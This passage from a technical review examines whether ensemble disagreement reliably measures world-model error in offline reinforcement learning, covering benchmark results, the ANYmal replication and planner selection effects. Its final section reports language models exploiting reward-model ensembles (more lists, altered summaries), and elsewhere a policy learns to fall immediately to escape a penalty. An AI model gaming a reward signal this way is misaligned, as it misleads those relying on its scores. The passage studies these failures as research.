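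Yu and colleagues tested disagreement as an alternative penalty, measuring it as the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the member prediction furthest from it. On two standard datasets, the resulting policies performed about equally well. On two tasks that required the robot to depart from the recorded behaviour, the disagreement penalty led to lower returns, 3,577 against 4,017 on one task and 2,256 against 2,531 on the other.

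### What the benchmark scores show

Both teams tested their methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one. Across 12 datasets, MOReL averaged 64, the best earlier method 55, and MOPO 37.

The clearest evidence that a penalty helps comes from tasks that the recorded behaviour didn't cover. In one, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" had to jump as high as possible while running, although the recording only showed it learning to run. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, more than twice that of the best recorded run. Without the penalty, the same method averaged −981, and its results varied enormously between training runs.

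The penalty hurt performance on other datasets. On one that mixes expert and mediocre runs of a hopping robot, MOPO scored 24. The method it builds on, which has no penalty, scored 56, and imitating the recorded actions scored 112. The theorem would rule out such a large shortfall against the recorded behaviour if the estimator were admissible and U were small for the old policy.

For the same hopping robot, Kidambi and colleagues varied MOReL's threshold and compared the return in the pessimistic model with the real return. They set each threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement on the recorded data.

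| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| None | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Up to a threshold of 1, the return in the model is a lower bound on the real return, as the theory predicts. At a threshold of 5 it no longer is, and without a threshold the return in the model is 30 percent too high. Disagreement can therefore support a useful lower bound on this task if someone sets the threshold correctly, but identifying the correct setting requires the real returns in the last column.

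### Failure with perfect dynamics

The penalties may produce good benchmark scores by keeping policies away from model errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. This removed all model errors, and they set every uncertainty penalty to zero. With u = 0, MOPO's theorem guarantees an optimal policy.

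The table gives the D4RL scores. The first two columns show MOBILE, which penalises disagreement. With its penalty at zero, MOBILE follows the same procedure as other penalty-based methods. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy.

| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 72 | 72 | 77 |
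| Cheetah, medium-expert | 108 | 85 | 109 |
| Hopper, medium | 107 | 17 | 102 |
| Hopper, mixed | 104 | 72 | 101 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 113 | 6 | 107 |
| Walker, medium | 88 | 7 | 101 |
| Walker, mixed | 90 | 8 | 86 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115 | 8 | 104 |

The cause lies in how these methods learn. They train a second network, Q(s, a), to estimate the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each step from s to s′ with reward r, training moves the estimate towards a target:

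Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The update corrects Q at s and treats the value at s′ as already right. In ordinary reinforcement learning this works because the agent continues from s′ and later corrects that value too. But offline methods usually stop a rollout after a few steps to keep model errors from building up.

Suppose a rollout can reach a certain state only on its last step, whatever the policy does. The state then appears in the training data as s′ but never as s, so no update corrects its value. Sims and colleagues call it an *edge-of-reach* state. If its value is too high, the error passes to the state before it and further back. The policy is trained to choose actions with high values, so it moves towards the uncorrected states, and the overestimate grows.

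Two findings support this account. First, with a learned model and the penalty removed, the estimated values rose above 10¹⁰, which would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step. The model's rewards were between 2 and 5 per step, about the same as in the real environment, so exaggerated rewards cannot explain the explosion. The second finding comes from a simple task in which a point moves across a plane and the model is exact. With rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, the values exploded and the policy ignored the reward. Inserting the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, about 0.4 percent of the states in training, solved the problem.

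RAVL trains an ensemble of Q networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their value estimates for the next state, s′. The estimates differ more at states where training never corrects them, so the lowest one tends to be conservative. With learned models, RAVL roughly matched the best earlier methods on the D4RL benchmark without any penalty for uncertain dynamics.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident. The penalties rise with distance from the recorded data, and edge-of-reach states tend to be far from that data too. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value estimates was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These correlations fit the explanation but leave much of the penalty's effect unexplained.

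The result does not show that errors in the dynamics are harmless. Sims and colleagues note that models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, and that other environments may suffer from both dynamics errors and the edge-of-reach problem. On a benchmark with camera images, they kept a disagreement penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the scores. All their experiments used short rollouts, whereas MOReL's original planner simulated episodes of 400 or 500 steps. The edge-of-reach mechanism therefore probably matters less for MOReL, and the 30 percent overestimate for the hopping robot looks more like ordinary model exploitation.

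The collapse also does not contradict MOPO's theorem, because the theorem assumes that training finds the best policy in the penalised model, and training on short rollouts did not. Since the model was exact, running the finished policy through it for a whole episode would have exposed the failure at once. The collapse does weaken the case for inferring good error estimates from good benchmark scores, because a penalty can raise the score without measuring the model's error well.

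### Later methods

Ensemble penalties are still in use in late 2026. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures uncertainty by the largest predicted standard deviation, as MOPO does. It treats return and uncertainty as separate goals instead of fixing λ, and produces a range of policies that balance them differently. It acknowledges that its predictions of both may be wrong outside the data.

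*MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a dataset with 200 transitions from a simulator with different dynamics for every transition from the target environment. MOPO did badly on the pooled data because its model mostly learned the simulator's dynamics. Guo and colleagues improved the results by giving the model separate components for actions in the two environments, and they kept a MOPO-style penalty. Ensemble disagreement would be a poor warning in such a case, because training on the pooled data biases every member towards predicting the simulator's behaviour.

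Some methods described in He's survey need no explicit estimate of the model's error. COMBO lowers the estimated values of imagined behaviour that departs from the data. RAMBO trains the model to predict low returns for the current policy while still fitting the recorded data. ARMOR compares a policy with a reference policy under the least favourable model. According to He, no approach had achieved an absolute performance guarantee that does not depend on the data as of 2023.

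Bayesian methods treat the dynamics as a random variable: the planner keeps a probability distribution over possible models instead of relying on one model and a penalty. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, do this in four steps:

1. They train a large pool of networks on the recording and draw ten from it.
2. For a given state and action, each of the ten predicts the value of what comes next.
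3. The planner keeps the five lowest predictions.
4. It averages these five, giving more weight to the lower ones.

PhyB averaged 91 on 18 D4RL datasets, against 88 for the best earlier method in the comparison. In a task with much more randomness, selling a currency at a fluctuating exchange rate, PhyB scored 102 and MOPO scored 65. This may be because MOPO's penalty also applies to randomness that the model predicts correctly.

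Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the predicted return can exceed the real one. They describe the prediction as a strict lower bound if the true dynamics are almost certainly among the sampled models. This is a form of *realizability*, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses considered. They consider the condition easy to meet with good data and a large pool of networks. Good data and a large pool are reasons to expect accurate networks, but an accurate network is still not identical to the real dynamics. Adding more networks trained on the same data also doesn't remove the error they all share.

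Even when the condition holds, the theorem allows the predicted return to exceed the real one by some margin, because the average of the five predictions is too high if the true dynamics match the lowest. With the paper's standard settings and a discount factor of 0.99, this margin is about 53 points. That is over half the maximum return if rewards are at most 1, and a smaller share on benchmarks with larger rewards. In the paper's own test with the simulated cheetah, the predicted return stayed below the real one.

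Other Bayesian methods differ in how much pessimism they add. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* gives every network the same initial probability and then reweights them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses long rollouts and, as its title indicates, no explicit pessimism.

### From return to the probability of failure

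Even if someone had an admissible error estimator, the result would be a lower bound on the average return, and policies with very different risks can have similar averages. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. A policy that walks slowly, earns 0.9 per step and never falls has a return of 90. A policy that earns 1 per step, but in 5 percent of runs falls immediately and earns nothing, has an average return of 95, so a planner that maximises average return prefers it.

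A bound on return does limit the probability of failure if failure always costs reward. Suppose a robot earns at most 1 per step and nothing after a fall. A fall within n steps then costs it at least 100γⁿ of the maximum return of 100, so

P(fall within n steps) ≤ (100 − J(π)) / (100γⁿ).

For ANYmal, a guaranteed return of 90 only shows that the probability of a fall within two seconds (100 steps) is at most 27 percent. To show that it is at most one in a thousand, the guaranteed return would have to be above 99.96. To show the same limit for a fall within 20 seconds, the guaranteed return would have to be within about four millionths of a point of 100, because of discounting.

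A better approach is to apply the telescoping lemma to a different reward. Give the policy 1 when it first enters a failure state, 0 at all other times, and no discount. Over a run of n steps, the return is then exactly the probability of failure. V lies between 0 and 1, so λ shrinks from 99 to 1, and the penalty becomes an addition:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure in the model) + expected sum of u over the n steps

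MOReL's construction yields a similar bound. If reaching HALT counts as a failure, the real probability of failure over n steps is at most the probability in the pessimistic model plus nα. To keep the total error within one in a thousand, u or α must average no more than 0.00001 per step over two seconds of walking, and no more than 0.000001 over 20 seconds.

Penalties designed for return can also be too lenient for safety. MOPO lets a policy take a few risky actions and then go back to familiar states, which Yu and colleagues see as an advantage over MOReL. If λ is 1 and u is 0.5, one such action lowers the penalized return by half a point, even when the uncertainty is about whether the robot will fall. Yu and colleagues also write that offline reinforcement learning needs much more work before it is robust enough for safety-critical use.

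## How well disagreement ranks and sizes a model's errors

The bounds on return and on the probability of failure depend on a number that is never smaller than the model's true error. Planners often use disagreement instead. To test this substitute, researchers compare disagreement with the actual error on many predictions, using cases where a simulator or a recording supplies the true next state. Disagreement *ranks* errors if it is larger where the error is larger, and *sizes* them if it is about as large as the error.

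### What ranking and sizing are good for

The usual measure of ranking is Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates the predictions' ranks by spread with their ranks by error, both from smallest to largest. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. A common measure of sizing is *coverage*, the share of true values that lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, using the spread as the standard deviation. If errors follow a normal distribution and the spread has the right size, coverage is 68 percent within one standard deviation and 95 percent within two.

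A planner can find a good policy even if the ensemble's disagreement doesn't match the size of the model's errors. If disagreement is a tenth of the error everywhere, a penalty weight λ ten times larger gives the same penalised rewards, and therefore the same policy, as if the two were equal. MOReL uses a threshold, so disagreement doesn't even have to be proportional to error. Any measure that ranks the predictions in the same order can mark the same region as unknown.

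A bound on the probability of failure has no adjustable weight, and it adds up the model's errors over the whole run. If the errors total 10 percentage points and the spread is a tenth of the error, a bound calculated from the spread allows for only 1 point. Engineers could multiply the spread by ten, but only if they had measured the errors, and the factor would have to cover the worst case as well as the typical one. In the example of the slipping foot, where the spread is 0.063 and the error is 3, the factor has to be at least 47.

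A high rank correlation does not rule out such cases. If the spread ranks 1,000 predictions in order of error, except that the prediction with the largest error has the smallest spread, the rank correlation is still 0.994. Yet premise 2 of the argument from agreement fails for that prediction, where it matters most.

### Tests on benchmark robots

Lu and colleagues tested six measures on two simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, the cheetah and the hopper. Five are MOPO's penalty, the largest pairwise difference, the ensemble standard deviation, the ensemble variance and the divergence of a random member from the rest. The sixth is how much the members' log-probabilities vary for a next state sampled from one of them.

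In the first test, the team trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on other datasets, which different policies had produced with the same robot. In the second test, which concerned model exploitation, the team trained policies inside the model without a penalty, chose from those whose return the model overestimated most, and recorded the states and actions that these policies reached in the model. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the real simulator to see what would have happened next. This gave them the model's error over a single step from a state that the policy visits in the model, which is the kind of error that MOPO's theorem concerns.

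The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the squared error of the predicted next state.

| Measure | Cheetah, other recorded data | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recorded data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
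| MOPO's penalty | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-probabilities | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence from the other members | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation ranked errors well on recorded data. On the hopper it did equally well when policies exploited the model, but on the cheetah its correlation with the errors fell from 0.82 to 0.61. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting errors that arise in offline training needs further work. MOPO's penalty, which ignores differences between the ensemble members, ranked errors almost as well as the best measures throughout. Much of the ranking ability therefore does not depend on disagreement.

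Ranking is also not quite enough for a penalty, because its size matters too. The standard deviation and the variance rank predictions in almost the same order, but the variance is squared, so it gives large values more weight. In the hopper experiments, policies trained with the variance never scored highly, but on the cheetah they were significantly better than those trained with the standard deviation.

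The team also used the measures as alarms for large errors. When they compared a random step from the 1 percent with the largest errors to a random step from the rest, the ensemble standard deviation was higher at the high-error step 93 percent of the time. That is a good result for an alarm, but in the other 7 percent of cases the members agreed more closely on the worse prediction. False alarms were also common. The average precision was 0.25, so roughly three in four alarms came from steps outside the worst 1 percent.

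The measures were worse at detecting distance from the training data than at detecting large errors. The same comparison was correct in 79 percent of cases for the most distant 10 percent of steps, against 90 percent for the 10 percent with the largest errors. Lu and colleagues suggest that the members' certainty about some distant states may explain why model-based methods work. They also connect this certainty with *feature collapse*, in which a network gives very different inputs nearly the same internal representation. If that happens in every member, the members may agree about an unfamiliar state because they process it like a familiar one.

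### Tests on newer world models

Many newer world models predict a *latent* state, a compressed representation that the network learns, often from camera images. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that researchers typically treat agreement between latent predictors as evidence that the model reflects the true dynamics. Vakalis (2026) measured how well such agreement tracks error on the simulated cheetah in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*.

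The first ensemble had five predictors that shared an image encoder but started from different random seeds. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. The correlation weakened with less familiar starting situations and with less familiar actions. For this ensemble, low disagreement about an unfamiliar action therefore carried almost no information about the error.

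Two other types of model did better in a test that mixed familiar and unfamiliar situations. The correlation was 0.78 for three runs of a model called TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for three runs of LeWorldModel. Distance from the training data reached only 0.52 and 0.14. Vakalis also tried averaging disagreement with a distance score, using a formula that had improved the ranking for the first ensemble. For both of the other models it made the ranking slightly worse. Vakalis recommends disagreement as the default signal for ranking errors, but only trusts it near the training data. (During long rollouts, some latent models drift towards familiar states, so disagreement can fall while the physical error grows.)

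Other fields offer favourable evidence. *A finite-element-inspired bipartite graph learned simulator for manufacturability assessment* (2026) describes a learned simulator of how metal sheets deform in a press. Across 25 test runs per case study, three independently trained copies of the simulator tended to make larger errors in the places where they disagreed more. The paper treats this disagreement as an indication of uncertainty, not as a calibrated interval.

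In *MOTO*, Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024) compared disagreement directly with lost performance. A simulated robot arm learned kitchen tasks from camera images, first from recordings and then from its own trials. As it learned, the team repeatedly measured how far its policy fell short of an expert's and how much the ensemble disagreed along the expert's trajectories. They report that disagreement bounded the shortfall "up to a choice of the penalty scale", as the theory predicts. The test covers a single task, and because the scale could be chosen freely, it supports a proportional relationship but doesn't show that disagreement can predict the size of the shortfall. More experience probably also reduces both quantities, so they would fall together even if disagreement were a poor guide to individual errors.

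### The ANYmal ensemble

The most detailed test of whether disagreement matches the size of the errors used the ANYmal ensemble. Li and colleagues had shown that the ensemble's disagreement and prediction error rise together along a rollout, and concluded that this "justifies its role as a trust metric" for policy optimisation. In November 2026, Singh checked the claim on the team's released network, using the 200-second recording cut into 20 non-overlapping stretches. In each stretch, the ensemble received 32 true states and then predicted up to 368 more from its own output and the recorded joint commands.

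Over rollouts of 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Part of this is due to time alone, because errors grow along any rollout and even a step counter correlates with them. Disagreement ranked the errors better than the counter did from 8 steps on. When Singh compared predictions at the same depth within the same rollout, a correlation of 0.42 remained, so disagreement does carry information about error beyond the effect of time, though much less than 0.90 suggests.

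A later experiment in Singh's audit of the same system used this ranking to decide when to correct a rollout, replacing the predicted state with the true one whenever disagreement was high. Making the same number of replacements on a fixed schedule gave a lower error over 368 steps.

The spread was much too small to show how large the errors were. Over 100 steps, only 4.6 percent of true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, instead of the expected 68 percent. Even for a single step from a true state, the figure was only 16 percent. Reaching 68 percent would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 for one step, 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368 steps.

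At one step, the squared error was 174 times what the spread implied. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, disagreement then accounts for less than 1 percent of the members' average squared error, and comparing the members alone cannot reveal the rest. In the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, such comparisons revealed 5 to 15 percent of the reducible loss.

Singh found two causes in the design. The first is that the five members share a recurrent network, or trunk. The trunk contains 89 percent of the parameters each member uses, and an error in its summary of the history affects every member's prediction. To measure the effect of sharing, Singh trained five complete networks separately. At 100 steps, their ratio of error to spread was half that of an ensemble with a shared trunk. The separate networks also have 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so some of the improvement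 may come from their size.

The other cause is the rollout procedure. After each step, the released evaluation code averages the members' predictions and feeds the average back to all of them as the next input. At step 100, the members therefore start from the same state, so their spread can reflect only how differently they predict that one step, not the error that built up over the previous 99. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent.

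The table compares the released network with ensembles that Singh trained on part of the recording. It shows how much the squared error exceeded what the spread implied, and the coverage when each member continues from its own predictions.

| Ensemble of five | Test stretches | Squared error relative to spread, 1 step | Coverage, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released network, shared trunk | 20 | 174 | 33% |
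| Singh's network, shared trunk | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Singh's separate networks | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |

Separate networks with separate rollouts come fairly close to 68 percent coverage, the most favourable result for ensembles in the study, but this result rests on four stretches from two episodes. In a larger test on 20 stretches, with three separate networks instead of five, coverage was 48 percent. Even with separate networks, the error at a single step was larger than the spread implied, so part of the shortfall is not caused by the trunk or the rollout.

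A measure that includes the members' predicted noise might have caught some of the shared error, but in this system the predicted noise is practically zero. The code draws a random sample from each predicted distribution and trains the network to bring that sample close to the true value. If the network predicts mean μ and standard deviation σ and the true value is y, the average penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²

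which is lowest when σ is zero, however noisy the data. In the released network, the predicted standard deviation at one step is 1,827 times smaller than the error. Li and colleagues had read the low value as a sign that the environment has little randomness.

### What rescaling repaired

The spread ranks errors well, so it seems reasonable to correct its size afterwards. For each rollout length, Singh calculated one multiplier for the spread from nine of the ten episodes and tested it on the tenth, a procedure similar to conformal calibration. For the released network, this brought coverage to within ten percentage points of 68 percent at every length tested.

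The multiplier did not correct the tails of the error distribution. At 100 steps, 84 percent of errors fell within two standard deviations instead of the expected 95, so errors beyond that range were about three times as frequent as they should have been. The errors include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, and a multiplier changes a distribution's width but not its shape. This is a serious gap for safety because a robot is more likely to fall from a rare large error than from a typical one.

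Singh's own networks allowed a stricter test, on episodes they had not trained on. Coverage at 100 steps averaged 67 percent across these episodes, which is almost exactly right. But when Singh checked each multiplier separately on each episode and rollout length, only 72 of 180 checks fell within the accepted range. The intervals were too narrow in some cases and too wide in others, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

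Wang and colleagues point out that calibration over all cases does not guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical ones. They recommend measuring how coverage and disagreement change with rollout depth, and comparing uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with uncertainty just before a safety violation. The ANYmal recording cannot be used for this comparison because it contains no falls.

The replication covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and one simulated dataset. The released network may have been trained on the episodes Singh used to test it. In Singh's own ensembles, testing on training data made no clear difference at one step but made the spread look better at 100 steps, so the released network's true coverage may be below 4.6 percent. Singh did not test the rollouts that Li and colleagues used to train policies, in which each imagined robot follows a single member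 of the ensemble. Singh also trained no policies, so the replication doesn't show how much the wrong scale matters in practice.

### Whether a tuned weight can correct the scale

Defenders of disagreement penalties can reply that Li and colleagues never claimed a calibrated interval, and that they tuned the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.5 or less, the policy exploited the model, and with 2 or more, it became too cautious. With weights in between, it learned to walk well enough to be used on the real robot. If the spread is too small by a constant factor, tuning the weight corrects for it.

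Lu and colleagues provide further support. Their training procedure adjusted the weight automatically, with the same settings for all 12 datasets, and reached an average score of 49. MOPO, with a weight chosen for each dataset, scored 34 when they ran it. Their method also used the ensemble standard deviation and longer rollouts, so the weight was not the only difference.

Singh accepts that a weight can absorb a constant factor between the spread and the error, but objects that this factor grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. This is less damaging than it seems, because MOPO's theorem requires a limit on the error of each single step, starting from the state the model has reached. The factor of 31 compares the spread with all the error accumulated since the start of the rollout, and Singh agrees that a penalty on single steps does not have to cover that.

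A better objection is that the right weight differs between models. At one step, the released network needs a multiplier of 6.6, while Singh's own shared-trunk ensembles need 2.6. When Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on each dataset, the weight for the ensemble standard deviation ranged from 0.99 to 37. Other settings varied too, so this range does not directly measure the error in scale. *UNIQ* also describes the scale of ensemble spread as dependent on the task.

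The spread can also overestimate a model's errors, as Benechehab and colleagues found for a hopper ensemble on held-out recorded data. They attribute this to the ensemble standard deviation adding the differences between members to each member's predicted variance, which was already about the right size. An overestimate keeps a safety bound valid but makes a planner more cautious than necessary.

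Singh's later audit did train policies, including one that failed when the penalty weight from one model was reused with another. Singh trained new ANYmal ensembles on data from a different physics simulator. While a policy known to work walked inside them, their members disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04 on average, against 0.46 for the released network. With the weight unchanged, the penalty was therefore 2.3 to 4.4 times as large. In the ensemble with the most training data, the penalty exceeded any reward the policy could get by walking. Falling ended the imagined episode and with it the penalty, so the policy learned to fall at once, and its episodes shortened from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of the failure to mistakes in training the new models and has not tested whether a smaller weight would have prevented it.

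The same audit also found evidence that disagreement can rank models. Singh made 18 slightly retrained copies of the released network, trained policies in each and tested whether those policies walked in the physics simulator. The members' disagreement while the known policy walked inside each copy predicted the results well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Prediction error one or eight steps ahead ranked the copies partly in reverse order. However, every copy came from the same network, and disagreement may only have measured how far retraining had moved each copy from it.

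A team that can test policies on the real robot can find a weight that works for its own model. Those trials show which weight produces good policies, but they don't measure the model's error at a given state, which a safety bound needs.

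## Agreed errors in long rollouts and under optimisation

Premise 3 of the argument from agreement requires that, where the members agree, their error stays small over the whole plan. But small errors can add up over many steps, and a plan that an optimiser chose for its high score is more likely than a random one to depend on the models' mistakes.

### How agreed errors add up

Suppose all five members make the same mistake of 1 millimetre per step about the robot's position. Disagreement is zero at every step, but if the mistakes simply add, the prediction is 10 centimetres off after 100 steps. In a rollout, an error usually also affects later predictions. If each step multiplies the existing error by a factor L and adds a new error b, the error after n steps is

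eₙ = b(Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1).

With b at 1 millimetre and n at 100, the error is 2.6 metres if L is 1.05 and 2 centimetres if L is 0.95.

When each member continues from its own predictions, the factor L also acts on the differences between members. If L is 0.95, an initial difference of 1 millimetre shrinks to 0.006 millimetres after 100 steps, while the shared error settles at 2 centimetres. Members that damp errors can therefore converge on a wrong prediction.

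In the audit of ANYmal's simulator, Singh measured this damping by running two copies of the same network from almost identical starting points with the same joint commands. Over two seconds, the gap between the copies grew about 3.4-fold in networks trained to predict one step ahead, but shrank to about 40 percent of its initial size in networks trained on eight steps of their own predictions. Damping did not make the predictions right, since 17 of 97 networks did worse at 100 steps than assuming that the robot's state never changes, and 15 of those 17 did not amplify small differences. Real ensemble members would not merge completely, because they have different weights and can settle on different errors.

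Training affects how long a rollout stays accurate. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests two world models of the ANYmal D robot against a stretch of recorded motion. The model trained with fixed eight-step rollouts no longer tracked the robot's pose at all by step 96. The other, whose training rollouts varied in length with the model's uncertainty, tracked the pose for 160 steps with joint errors of about 0.08 radians.

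### Imagined rollouts that drift back to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks the error that builds up over a rollout. They studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images. Each new image corrects the model's latent state while the agent acts, but an imagined rollout has no new images, so the model relies on its own predictions.

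The team trained agents on four simulated tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and moving a cheetah, a hopper and a walker, with five training runs per task. They trained five networks to predict the next latent state and measured disagreement as the divergence between the networks' predictions. A decoder translated latent states into body positions. The team ran the same actions in the simulator to get the true positions.

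In each training run, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and imagined ten rollouts of 50 steps from each. From the unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of the familiar ones. From the familiar states, it stayed low throughout. In both cases the predicted body positions moved further and further from the true ones.

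The paper's explanation is that imagined rollouts drift towards latent states that are common in the training data, even when the actions would not lead there. Once a rollout reaches such a state, the five networks agree about the next step, and they may well be right about what normally follows from that state, but the simulated body is in a different one. The imagined state can therefore be wrong even when disagreement is low, because low disagreement shows only that the next step from that state is predictable.

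Stopping a rollout when disagreement rises would help with the unfamiliar starting states, where disagreement was high at first, but not with the familiar ones, where it never rose. The measure also could not add up past errors, because each of the five networks predicted a single step from a state that another network had reached. ANYmal's evaluation code has a similar weakness, and its spread captured more of the error once each member continued from its own predictions. The same change might help less in Dreamer-type models if all the members drift towards the same familiar states.

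The imagined rollouts also predicted too much reward. When the team let new images correct the latent state at every step, the reward predictions were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the agent often performs well in the familiar states, so a rollout that drifts towards them also drifts towards high reward. This error would be dangerous in a safety check, because a rollout that should end in a fall could return to normal running with every ensemble member in agreement.

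For contrast, the team looked at an ensemble that predicts a cheetah's measured positions and speeds directly. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high. This fits Singh's finding that disagreement in the ANYmal ensemble rises with the error, though far too little. But the cheetah comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the team chose the unfamiliar example for its high disagreement, which was the highest on average.

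Berger and colleagues call the drift an observation rather than a definitive finding, because their evidence for it is two-dimensional plots of the best run on each task. They have no formal account of the mechanism. They have stronger evidence that disagreement does not track the error, from 500 rollouts for each combination of task and type of starting state. The decoder is imperfect, but in rollouts from familiar starts its positions stayed accurate when images corrected the latent state, so the decoder cannot explain why the error grew without images. They found similar results in a second version of the model, with categorical latent states, but tested no other kind of latent model.

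### Agreement about a plan chosen for its score

The rollouts in these tests started from states the researchers picked, and no planner searched for errors in the predictions. Selection by a planner adds a separate problem, which can arise even in a single step.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans whose real values follow a standard normal distribution. Every ensemble member predicts the value of 990 plans exactly and overestimates the value of each of the other ten by 5. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value.

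| Plan | Average predicted value | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| A random plan | 0.05 | 0 |
| The plan the planner picks | 6.54 | 1.54 |
| The best of the 990 correctly predicted plans | 3.24 | 3.24 |

The planner picks one of the ten overrated plans in all but about three cases in a million. When the members agree on a randomly drawn plan, their prediction has a 99 percent chance of being right, but when they agree on the plan the planner picked, it is almost certainly wrong.

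Neither a disagreement penalty nor using the lowest prediction of any member changes the scores here, because the members agree exactly on every plan. If they disagreed slightly about the 990 other plans, the penalty would lower those plans' scores and make a bad choice even more likely.

Overestimates matter much more than underestimates. A shared error of −5 on ten plans would do little harm, because the planner would not choose them. An equal error on all 1,000 plans would not change the planner's choice, but it would make any absolute claim about the chosen plan false, such as an estimate of its probability of failure.

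Searching more widely makes the problem worse. If 1 percent of possible plans are overrated in this way, ten plans chosen at random have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one overrated plan. The chance is 63 percent with 100 plans and above 99.99 percent with 1,000.

When a planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even without shared errors. Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and the planner's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it can occur even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. Averaging over an ensemble reduces the part of the curse that comes from individual errors, but not the part that comes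 from shared ones.

Researchers in other fields similarly rely on agreement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys studies that use a model to estimate the gain from a new policy. Nineteen of them (36 percent) defend their estimates as stable, for example across resampled versions of the data. Stability here means that models with a common source of data agree, so it has the same weakness.

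Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit on the damage. They study ensembles of models that score a language model's answers, but the mathematics applies equally to plans. If a planner picks the candidate with the highest average score out of K, the expected overestimate is at most

m + √(2v ln K).

Here m is the average error over all candidates, and v bounds how widely the ensemble's error varies around m. If m is 0 and v is 1, the limit is 2.1 for ten candidates and 3.7 for 1,000.

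To be valid, v has to cover rare, large errors as well as typical ones. In the example with 1,000 plans, the variance of the error over all plans is only about 0.25. Using this figure for v gives a limit of 1.9, but the chosen plan is overrated by 5. Afrin and Shihab warn that a measured variance is not enough to justify v. They also prove that the scores alone do not determine the shared error. Raising a candidate's real quality and lowering the shared error by the same amount leaves every member's score unchanged.

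### Optimisation against reward-model ensembles

The best-documented tests of optimisation against ensembles come from work on language models. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train a language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings, and the language model can exploit errors in the reward model much as a robot's policy exploits errors in a world model.

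Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five networks at each of three model sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each network five times on the same human judgements to produce reward models. They built some ensembles from reward models that shared a pretrained network and others from reward models that each came from a different one. All the reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data.

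Ensembles helped, especially those with separate pretraining. In one test, a system picked the highest-scoring of several summaries, and a larger reward model rated its choice above the summary from an unoptimised language model in 85.3 percent of cases when a single reward model did the scoring. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble built from one pretrained network and 90 percent for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Penalising disagreement, by subtracting the members' standard deviation from their average score, made little difference.

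Training the language model against an ensemble of reward models still led to outputs that every member of the ensemble overrated. When the goal was helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent in the human-rated data to about 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and they became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the outputs far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

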